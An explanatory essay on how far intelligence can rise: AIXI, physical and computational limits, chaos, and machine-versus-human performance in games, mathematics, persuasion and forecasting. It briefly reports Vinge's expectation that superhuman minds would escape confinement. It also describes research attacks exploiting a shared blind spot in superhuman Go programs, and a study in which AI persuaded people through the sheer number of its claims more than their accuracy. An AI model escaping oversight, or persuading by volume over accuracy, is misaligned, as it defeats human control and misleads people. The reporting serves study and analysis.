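Even a perfect agent can fail if it lacks information. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" and giving the note to anyone who answers yes. After a few rounds an intelligent player will always say yes, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player might miss the pattern, say no and survive. An agent scores well by making choices that are sensible given the evidence, so the agent at the top of the scale would still need to learn about the world and could be unlucky.

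No computer can run AIXI. To calculate an environment's weight, a computer would have to find the shortest program that describes that environment. Some candidate programs run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Even with the weights, searching through every possible future would take far too long.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a computer can't, in general, even approach AIXI's choices by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. One difficulty is that two actions may be equally good, and no finite calculation can always confirm a tie. But a computer can approach the choices of an agent that accepts an action very close to the best.

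A companion paper, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), shows that ordinary programs can score as close to AIXI as we like. The paper's version of the score gives very little weight to rewards in the distant future, so a program could use a table of AIXI's actions for every situation that might arise in the first k steps and do anything afterwards. Such a program exists in theory, but nobody could build it. If each step had ten possible outcomes and k were 100, the table would need up to 10^100 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

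Genewein and colleagues say that known algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power. For the brute-force versions, however, they say that steady gains require very rapid growth in computing power. They also suggest that training a large model to predict text may be a limited form of the same method, since good prediction depends on finding short descriptions of the data. They say this argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

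### What the score leaves open

The length of a program depends on its language, or more precisely on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. A program for one machine will run on another if a translator is added, so changing the machine changes K by at most the translator's length. This hardly matters for many purposes, but it can matter here because K is an exponent in the score. If the translator is 100 bits long, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

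Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can get a very low score when the machine used to weight environments is changed. They took the first action of a version of AIXI built for one machine and imagined an environment where that action leads to no reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. A suitable second machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes very close to the top score on some machine.

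Leike and Hutter accept that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a good test of which machines are natural. We could require a natural machine to have a short translator to and from some standard machine, but we would then have to choose the standard. Every machine has a top score, but which agents come close to it depends on the machine, so we can't use the score to work out how far people are from the top unless we first agree on a machine. Legg and Hutter also wrote that it is hard to know how well a person would do in complex environments.

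It is also unclear why we should care about an average over all computable worlds when we live in only one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with knowledge of the Earth can do better here than AIXI, and that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car. Genewein and colleagues argue that, for a fair comparison, AIXI must first learn from the same data as the car's software, but they accept that a specialised program may still do better on a narrow set of tasks. AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks becomes very broad.

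*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to base intelligence on decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting those environments as it does. Genewein and colleagues consider counting only tasks that interest humans now or will in the future. This would bring the score closer to what people mean by intelligence, but many of the proofs about AIXI would no longer hold.

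The theory is also hard to apply to a population of minds. AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable environments, and AIXI itself isn't computable, so they exclude any world that contains another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent extension that allows for several such agents.

### A society that speeds up

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, applies these ideas to a whole society of artificial minds. He imagines people or other intelligent agents living inside a simulated world, and asks what would happen if the computers running it became faster.

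If everything in the simulation sped up equally, the inhabitants would notice no change, because their conversations, sunsets and simulated experiments would speed up along with their thoughts. They could detect the speedup only by looking at the outside world, which would appear to slow down. People outside would see the society advance so quickly that they could eventually no longer follow it, although no individual in it had become more intelligent.

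If the minds that design faster computers also run on them, each doubling of speed could take half as long as the last. In theory, the speed would become infinite within a finite time, as in Eth and Davidson's accelerating example. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this, though he thinks computers could improve enormously before reaching physical limits.

The result is different if the minds speed up but their surroundings do not, as with AI researchers who depend on laboratories in the physical world. They have more time to think about each observation but receive fewer observations for each hour of thought. At 100 times human speed, a one-day experiment would feel like 100 days. Hutter expects the extra thought to improve decisions, but suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information.

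Extra computing power could also go into running more minds instead of faster ones. Hutter argues that each mind's intelligence would then stay bounded, because its share of the computing power would be bounded. The society might invent things faster, and as a whole it might be more intelligent than its members, as an ant colony seems to be. He doubts that any such gains would continue without limit, and sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more people take part in them.

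### Hutter on whether intelligence is bounded

If the world consisted only of noughts and crosses, intelligence would clearly have a limit. Some strategies never lose, and nobody can play better than that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by following every possible game to the end is far beyond any computer we could build. Players can keep improving without ever reaching the limit.

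Hutter thinks the real world may be like chess, with AIXI as the perfect player, or may be so much richer that intelligence has no real limit. The answer also depends on how intelligence is measured. If a perfect player has an intelligence I of 1, then players at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 seem to be approaching a ceiling. On the scale 1 / (1 − I), the same players score 10, 100 and 1,000, and there is no maximum. Even on a bounded scale, the last improvements can matter, since a very small advantage can decide who wins a contest.

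We would learn more from knowing where people are on the scale. Hutter considers whether we are close to the top. If we are, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible. He doubts that we are but can't rule it out. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he sees no good argument that this progression stops just above us.

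### What physics allows

Thinking takes energy, at least as brains and present computers do it. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A data centre with a gigawatt of power could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second.

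Reversible computing is an exception even to this limit. As Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, without erasing anything. Such a computer could in principle recover the energy it used, but every real computer makes errors, and correcting them requires erasing information.

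Computing speed also has limits. Hans Bremermann estimated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process no more than about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second. Lloyd rejects part of Bremermann's reasoning but reaches a similar figure from a later theorem, which limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is a constant from quantum mechanics. A one-kilogram computer that used all the energy in its mass could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

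Lloyd calls this machine the "ultimate laptop", but it is unlikely to be built. It would be a plasma at nearly a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a tighter limit of about 10^42 operations a second for a one-kilogram computer that does one step at a time. Lloyd's more realistic design stores a bit on each atom of ordinary matter and could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

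Jacob Bekenstein found that a system's size and energy limit how much memory it can have. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of radiation filling the same volume would hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, and one bit per atom would give about 10^25. A laptop with one terabyte of storage holds about 10^13.

| | Physical limit | NVIDIA H100 chip | Human brain |
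|---|---|---|---|
| Power | None for a single device | 700 watts | About 20 watts |
| Operations a second, from about a kilogram | 5.4 × 10^50 | About 10^15 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| Energy | 2.9 × 10^−21 joules to erase a bit | 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation | 2 × 10^−15 to 2 × 10^−14 joules per operation |
| Speed of signals | 300,000 km a second | About 200,000 km a second in optical fibre between machines | Up to about 100 metres a second |

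The figures for the brain's operations are estimates that Hutter quotes, and they are very uncertain. If they are right, an H100 uses between 35 and 350 times as much energy per operation as the brain, and so is much further from Landauer's limit. The table exaggerates the distance from the limit for both, because one operation usually erases many bits. But even if each of the chip's operations erases a thousand bits, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum energy.

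A gigawatt could power 50 million human brains. Ignoring cooling and other equipment, it could also power about 1.4 million H100s, which together would perform as many operations as 140,000 to 1.4 million brains. With chips at Landauer's limit, again assuming a thousand erased bits for each operation, a gigawatt would power as many operations as 35 billion to 350 billion brains perform. There are only about eight billion people, so this limit would allow a single data centre to run a very large civilisation.

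The time signals take to travel also limits how closely minds can work together. Light in a fibre crosses a data centre one kilometre wide in about 5 microseconds. A fast nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross the brain, 300 times as long. In that time, light in a fibre could cross a computer about 300 kilometres wide.

Distance matters more to faster minds. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth by fibre. For minds at 100 times human speed, a question and its answer would seem to take 20 seconds. At a million times human speed, they would seem to take more than two days, too long for colleagues on opposite sides of the world to hold a normal conversation.

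The same problem would arise inside Lloyd's ultimate laptop. Each bit could change about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so the machine's parts would have to work mostly on their own. Lloyd finds that splitting the energy among more parts doesn't change the total number of operations a second. But a computer near the physical limit could do much more work per second on tasks that divide well than on a long chain of steps where each step needs the result of the last.

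### Problems that no method solves

Some limits would remain even with unlimited energy and time. In the 1936 paper that described the clerk with his squared paper, Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist.

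This limits what intelligence can achieve. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could search for an exception and stop if it found one. A perfect checker could tell whether that program would ever stop, which would settle the conjecture, and many others like it, without any mathematical insight. A few years before Turing's result, Gödel had shown that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program can list leaves some true statements unproved.

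However, neither result prevents anyone from solving a particular problem. Programmers often prove that a program will stop, and a more intelligent mind could presumably do so for more programs. As far as we know, people can't solve the general problem either. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees and has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. If he were right, people might be able to understand something that digital minds never could. Genewein and colleagues mention his proposal but note that the opposite view, that a computer can simulate any physical process, is widely accepted.

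### Problems that take too long

Other problems have a method that always works but may take too long to be useful. A salesman who wants the shortest route through 20 cities and back has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from. A computer that checked 10^15 routes a second would need about a minute to check them all. With 30 cities, it would need 140 million years. A million such computers would reduce this to 140 years, but a 31st city would raise it to more than 4,000 years.

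Finding the shortest route that visits every place on a list is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every case would also provide fast methods for a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling, design and logic. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), Keith Adams argues that the theory of computational hardness is a better basis for judging what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence. *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* also warns that some ordinary tasks remain difficult.

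The salesman's problem also shows why these limits may matter less than they seem to, since it can be solved without checking every route. In 2006, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip design. For a map of 1.9 million places around the world, researchers have a route that is provably within 0.05% of the shortest. NP-hardness concerns exact methods that work for every case, including the worst, and *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that such results have no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people.

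Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues more broadly that people who expect such limits to keep AI weak also overlook extra resources, constant factors and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. A delivery company can beat its competitors by finding a slightly better route, without finding the perfect one. A program that is a thousand times more efficient than another is a thousand times more useful to a business, even if complexity theory puts both in the same class.

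This is a good reply to the claim that complexity theory sets an upper limit on intelligence in general. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* reasonably points out that the theory is still a decent guide to which problems will be hard. Cryptography relies on problems that seem to be hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible keys. Even if an ordinary computer at room temperature erased only one bit for each key it tried, trying them all would take as much energy as nearly three trillion stars like the Sun emit in their lifetimes. No amount of intelligence makes that search practical. A very intelligent attacker would instead look for a mistake in the cipher's design or persuade someone to hand over the key.

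The theory itself could also change. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis among recent work by AI systems. This hypothesis is a widely used assumption about the minimum time needed to solve the hardest cases of one NP-hard problem. If one of the refutations is correct, some problems are easier than most researchers thought, though they may still be hard.

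### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they ruin a forecast. If errors double every d days, a forecast remains useful for about

T = d × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error)

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, today's measurements are accurate to half a degree, and an error of eight degrees makes the forecast useless. The error reaches eight degrees after four doublings, so the forecast is useful for eight days. Instruments twice as accurate would add only two days.

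| Accuracy of measurements | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| Today's, in the example | 8 days |
| A thousand times better | 28 days |
| A million times better | 48 days |

If the range of useful forecasts grew in proportion to accuracy, the last figure would be more than 20,000 years. A brilliant forecaster would have the same difficulty as an ordinary one, because both would lack information about the air that reasoning can't supply.

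In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, reached a more discouraging result. Errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to larger scales. In the usual theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide as another changes in about 63% of the time. If errors take five days to spread through the largest systems, they take about 3.1 days at half that size, 2.0 days at a quarter, and so on. Each time observers halve the size of the smallest eddy they can measure, they extend the forecast by less than they did the time before. The times add up to only about 13.5 days, even with infinitely many halvings. Lorenz's own model gave a limit of a little over two weeks.

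Meteorologists can already produce useful forecasts up to about ten days ahead, so people and their computers may be close to the limit on this task, though the limit isn't certain. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim reported in 2025 that an AI weather model could produce skilful forecasts beyond 30 days if they adjusted its starting conditions using later weather. But real forecasters don't have that information, and Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that a similar AI model didn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, the process behind Lorenz's limit. If the 2025 model also leaves out this process, its success is weak evidence about the real atmosphere.

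Chaos limits one way of achieving a goal, but there are often others. Even if a more intelligent mind couldn't predict when a storm would come, it could predict average conditions over a season, which don't depend on the exact position of each storm, or design buildings that would survive a storm on any date.

### How high the limits are

Intelligence has limits, and at a few tasks they are close to what people can already do. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and forecasting rain a month ahead may be impossible for any mind. But none of these limits is a reason to expect intelligence in general to stop near human level. The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on 20 watts, sends signals at a tiny fraction of the speed of light, and had to fit through a birth canal. These constraints come from human biology, and it would be a strange coincidence if they produced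 the best mind that physics allows.

Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter is about 35 orders of magnitude above present chips, but this doesn't mean that minds far above ours are within reach, because extra operations can bring very little extra ability. For example, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets an exhaustive search of the travelling salesman problem handle only two or three more cities. To judge how far intelligence could rise, we would need to know how much ability each increase in computing power would bring, as well as how much computing might be physically possible.

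## How far above the best humans have machines got in particular tasks?

There is no common scale for thinking ability in general, which makes it harder to say how much ability extra computing brings. Some tasks do have a scale, and in those we can see how far machines have passed the best people and, in a few, the best performance possible.

### Checkers has a known ceiling

Even a child can play noughts and crosses perfectly. Checkers, or draughts, is much harder, with about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Their computers worked backwards from the end of the game to find the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward from the start until every line of play needed for the proof reached one of those positions. The project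 ran from 1989 to 2007, with a long pause after 1996.

The resulting program can't lose from the starting position. It may still miss a win after an opponent's blunder, because the proof only had to show how to hold a draw.

An expert's results against other experts can make human play look closer to perfect than it is. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, but nearly all his opponents were people, who may have missed some of his mistakes. In 1992 he played 39 games against Chinook, a program from Schaeffer's research group. He won the match by four wins to two, but lost almost as many games in a few weeks as he had in the previous four decades. By 1996, Chinook was much stronger than any person.

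### A thousand rating points in chess

Chess uses a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is D points below an opponent's, the formula predicts an average score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player 400 points below an opponent should score about 9%.

ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) put Magnus Carlsen first in the world in December, at 2804. The free program Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 in May by CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against one another. If the two ratings can be compared directly, the gap of 988 points would put Stockfish as far above Carlsen as Carlsen is above a club player rated about 1800. Carlsen could expect about one draw in every 150 games against it, and no wins.

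The comparison is rough because the two lists have no players in common. Carlsen earned his rating in long games against people, whereas the CCRL list uses fast games between programs. CCRL also rates a newer version, Stockfish 18, at 4103 in the shuffled form of chess that Carlsen played against the crowd. The difference between the two versions' ratings probably comes more from the lists than from the programs. Handicap games compare people and machines directly. In 2016, Nakamura played four games against the program Komodo, starting each with extra material or extra moves. He drew three and lost one, and programs have become much stronger since.

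Chess has around 10^44 possible positions, far too many for it to be solved as checkers was, so Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth took another approach in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), comparing players' moves with those a strong program preferred. The average error fell steadily as ratings rose, and extending this trend to zero error gave a rating of about 3570.

| Weaker player | Stronger player | Rating gap | Weaker player's expected points in 100 games |
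|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana | Carlsen | 12 | 48 |
| Carlsen | Perfect player, on Regan and Haworth's estimate | About 770 | 1.2 |
| Carlsen | Stockfish 17.1 | 988 | 0.3 |

No program can play better than perfectly, so either the scales don't match or the estimate was too low. The estimate could easily be too low, because the program that evaluated the moves also made mistakes.

*Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports 27,000 games between a January version of Stockfish and other programs. Stockfish won 33%, drew 62% and lost 5%. Against Reckless, a strong rival, 69% of the games were draws. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw in chess, as it does in checkers, though nobody has proved it for chess. If they are right, even a perfect player could gain little against an opponent that rarely makes a losing mistake. Measured by results, the best programs may therefore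 be much closer to perfect play than to Carlsen.

### Stones from a perfect player

In Go, the weaker player can begin with extra stones on the board. Before computers overtook them, professionals commonly guessed that a perfect player could give them a head start of about three stones. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's leading player, and won. This was less than two years after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in even games. In 2019, Lee took two stones in two games against the Korean program HanDol and won one of them.

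The professionals were guessing, and they had never met anyone much better than themselves. If they were right, machines had covered most of the distance to perfect play within a few years. Programs have improved since, and nobody knows how many handicap stones a perfect player could give them.

Human Go players have improved as well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of stories about surprising behaviour by AI, cites a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues which found that professionals played better after superhuman programs appeared, partly because they broke away from traditional strategies. So the best players before 2016 had not reached the limit of what human brains could do, despite many centuries of study.

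### Where superhuman Go programs fail

A program can, on average, perform far better than the best people and still have weaknesses that an amateur can understand. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that researchers trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo did not defend in time. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

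Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added examples of the trap to its training. A new attacker still won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo did about a thousand times as much searching before each move as it needs for superhuman play.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games when the defender did a moderate amount of searching.
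- They built a program around a different type of neural network, and variants of the same trap defeated it too.

Stronger training made KataGo harder to beat, and its later versions easily defeated the original attacker. But it didn't learn the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured, which people learn quickly. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Playing an opponent with identical habits does little to make it explore unfamiliar positions.

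A million copies of KataGo would share this weakness, so letting them vote on each move wouldn't help. A population of AI minds could therefore have an enormous advantage in ordinary conditions and still lose to an opponent who had found a weakness they all shared.

### Mathematics beyond what people had proved

Mathematics has no equivalent of a chess rating, so researchers usually measure AI systems with sets of problems. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Progress has been very fast, but the people who write such a test already know the answers, so a perfect score doesn't show how much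 further a model could go.

Solving an open problem is better evidence that a system can go beyond what people have done. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the claim that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line. If true, it would tell mathematicians how far the number of primes can stray from their estimates. Levent Alpöge's proof, which he announced on 20 November 2026, consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take 16 years.

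The proof has been checked unusually thoroughly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two tools confirmed that its final theorem exactly matched the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved, based on set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The result is therefore very probably correct. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

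The machine's share of the credit is less clear. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. They spent about six weeks on the proof. Alpöge does not yet understand every argument, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands the proof. Anthropic, which built Claude, had said in August that Claude's methods were unlikely to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

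Together with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, this shows that people had proved far fewer theorems than could be proved. But it doesn't show that the proof needed an idea no person could have had. Mathematicians may find a much shorter version, and if they can follow it, Claude's advantage may turn out to have been speed, stamina and breadth of knowledge.

### Persuasion at machine speed

Researchers can measure persuasion by how much people change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

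The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, were paid for research and could win up to £1,000. Compared with an unrelated chat, they moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised donations by about 21 pence a person, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

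The second experiment helps explain the advantage. The debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half, whereas the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims.

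So most of the AI's advantage in these tests came from doing more in the same time. A human-level mind that ran faster might have had the same advantage without being a better judge of people. The results apply to text conversations between strangers. Human persuaders might do relatively better in speech or with people they know well. The effects also faded. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

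### When most of the outcome is noise

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with a lower score being better. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance of happening and nobody can learn anything more about it. A perfect forecaster says 70% every time and gets an average score of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

A forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. Even infinite intelligence would improve the second forecaster's score by only 0.01.

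In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, where lower is better, compared with 0.101 for the best language model. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. In that summer's Metaculus Cup, a public tournament with more than 500 entrants, an AI system from the British company Mantic finished eighth. Models have improved a great deal since, and may now be ahead. But on events that depend largely on chance, they can't gain a lead like Stockfish's over Carlsen, because there isn't that much room to improve on the best human forecasts.

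Predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime is an even clearer case. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a program that American courts have used, with volunteers who had no particular legal expertise and saw only a short description of each defendant. COMPAS was right 65% of the time. The volunteers were right 62% of the time on average, and 67% when they voted in groups. A formula that used only age and number of past convictions was as accurate as COMPAS.

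More data may not help if it leaves out what matters. In a 2020 study by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 160 research teams tried to predict how children and their families would be doing, using thousands of facts about each family. The best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades, and about a twentieth for outcomes such as a parent losing a job. They were barely better than a simple formula with four variables that an expert had chosen. None of these systems was as capable as today's models, but a more capable model would still have no data on an illness or a new teacher that no one had recorded. Such gaps are easier to overcome than the limits that chaos sets on weather forecasts, since researchers could in principle collect the missing facts.

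### What differences between people suggest

Adult brains are similar in size and energy use, yet a few people achieve far more than others. The correlation between brain size and IQ is commonly estimated at about 0.3, which would mean that size explains only about 9% of the variation in scores. Yudkowsky and others see this as evidence that minds could far surpass the best humans. If slightly different arrangements of the same material separate an average person from Einstein, then arrangements that evolution never tried might be much more capable.

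However, a moderate advantage in ability can produce a huge difference in achievement. The physicist William Shockley pointed out in 1957 that a scientist has to do several things well to publish a paper, including choosing a good problem, working on it effectively and knowing when to stop. If there are eight such steps, a scientist who is 50% better at each would produce 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much. This also gives some support to Yudkowsky's side, because an AI that was 50% better than the best scientist at all eight steps would gain by the same factor, unless experiments slowed it down.

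Variation among people also doesn't tell us how far the best of them can be surpassed. Children vary widely at noughts and crosses, but the best of them already play perfectly. A ceiling can't be inferred from a narrow gap between the top players either. The world's three leading chess players are within 12 rating points of one another, and Stockfish is about a thousand points above them all.

### Greenblatt's estimate

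In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated what each tenfold increase in effective compute would add once AI systems matched top human experts. He assumed that the increase comes from better algorithms and that developers divide it among more copies, higher speed and greater ability. On those assumptions, each tenfold increase would give them three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and about 1.2 standard deviations of extra ability.

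A standard deviation measures how widely people vary. If ability in a profession of two million people follows a normal distribution, someone one standard deviation above the average ranks about 300,000th. Someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above would be slightly better than the best person in the profession.

Greenblatt's median guess was that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after AI took over AI research. His scenario starts with 20,000 copies thinking at 50 times human speed, each slightly below the best human researchers. By the end of the year there would be about 20 million copies thinking at 200 times human speed, each around six standard deviations above the best people. That would put them 11 standard deviations above the middle of the profession, and he thinks human biology probably allows no more than seven to nine.

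He combined several kinds of evidence to get the figure for ability:

| Evidence | Standard deviations for each tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams such as the SAT and LSAT | About 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, at different points in its training | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

Some of these estimates, such as the one from brain size, extrapolate far beyond the data. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average have about 12% more brain volume and, on average, an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. It takes about 20 increases of 12% to make a brain ten times as large, which would add about 6 standard deviations of IQ if the same relationship held. But nobody has a brain that large, and larger brains may go with higher scores partly because of health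 or genes that affect both. Greenblatt therefore gave more weight to the AI models.

Those comparisons have problems too. The exams compared GPT-4 with ordinary test-takers, whereas his forecast concerns abilities beyond the best professionals. The gains also varied, from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 in calculus. Nearly all the evidence comes from within the human range or just above it.

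The shape of the curve above that range matters even more. Greenblatt also considered a model based on rank, in which each tenfold increase divides an AI's rank by 20, for example from 2,000th to 100th. After the millionfold increase, each copy would match the best person from about a million Earths. Finding someone eleven standard deviations above the middle of a normal distribution would take more than 10^21 Earths. Both models fit what he knows about people reasonably well, but when he applies them to machines, their results differ by a factor of more than a million billion. He prefers standard deviations because Go programs improved faster above human level than the rank model would predict.

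Greenblatt calls the exercise speculative, with huge error bars. He also warns that six standard deviations of extra ability may help little in some fields, even if they help a lot in AI research, where the best people already achieve far more than typical ones. The copies in his projection also become more able, so it does not support the plain claim.

### Three kinds of task

The measured cases fall into three groups, depending on what would limit a mind much more capable than ours:

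| Kind of task | Examples | What more ability would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly exhausted | Noughts and crosses, checkers, perhaps chess between the best programs | Few or no better results |
| Limited by noise or missing data | Reoffending, family outcomes, many political forecasts | A small gain, unless someone finds better data |
| Without a visible ceiling | Mathematics, the design of software and machines | Possibly a great deal, for as long as new ideas exist |

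People play almost perfectly in only the simplest of the games that have been completely solved. They had played chess and Go for centuries, often with a lifetime of training, and machines still passed them by a wide margin. This gives good reason to doubt that human ability is close to the limit in subjects that people have studied for less time or found harder to practise. But researchers chose chess and Go partly because computers could play millions of games and get the result of each immediately, so machines may progress more slowly where feedback is scarce.

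Ability may have a ceiling even if nobody can see it. Long before anyone reached that ceiling, extra ability might also stop being useful in mathematics or engineering, if the remaining discoveries were very difficult or hardly mattered.

One profession can include all three kinds of task. A doctor may already identify a simple fracture about as well as anyone could, but can't say exactly when a healthy patient will have a heart attack. A more intelligent doctor with the same records might predict it only slightly better. There is no apparent limit to how well someone could design a drug to prevent the attack, though testing it would still take years.

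## How can people judge what minds more capable than theirs could do?

Anyone who could predict every move a chess champion would make could play as well as the champion. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that someone who writes a chess program that plays better than any person can't predict its moves without a machine's help. The same difficulty affects medicine and mathematics. For example, anyone who could predict exactly what cure a more capable mind would find would already have that cure.

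Vinge, a novelist, ran into this problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on LessWrong, reprints his account. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected a similar story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In his 1993 essay, Vinge concluded that the arrival of superhuman intelligence is a point where "our models must be discarded". He said that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully felt an opaque wall across the future.

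Yet Vinge made many predictions about what lay behind the wall. He expected superhuman minds to design still better ones, escape confinement, and keep some human-equivalent minds as components. So he must have believed that people could know something about more capable minds, even though ordinary forecasts of technology would stop working.

People who take the stricter view often say that a superhuman mind would be to us as we are to insects. In an online debate that Vinge joined (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney called this analogy attractive but questioned it. One weakness of the analogy is that people, unlike insects, can form theories about stronger minds and test some of them against chess programs.

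### Predicting the result without the moves

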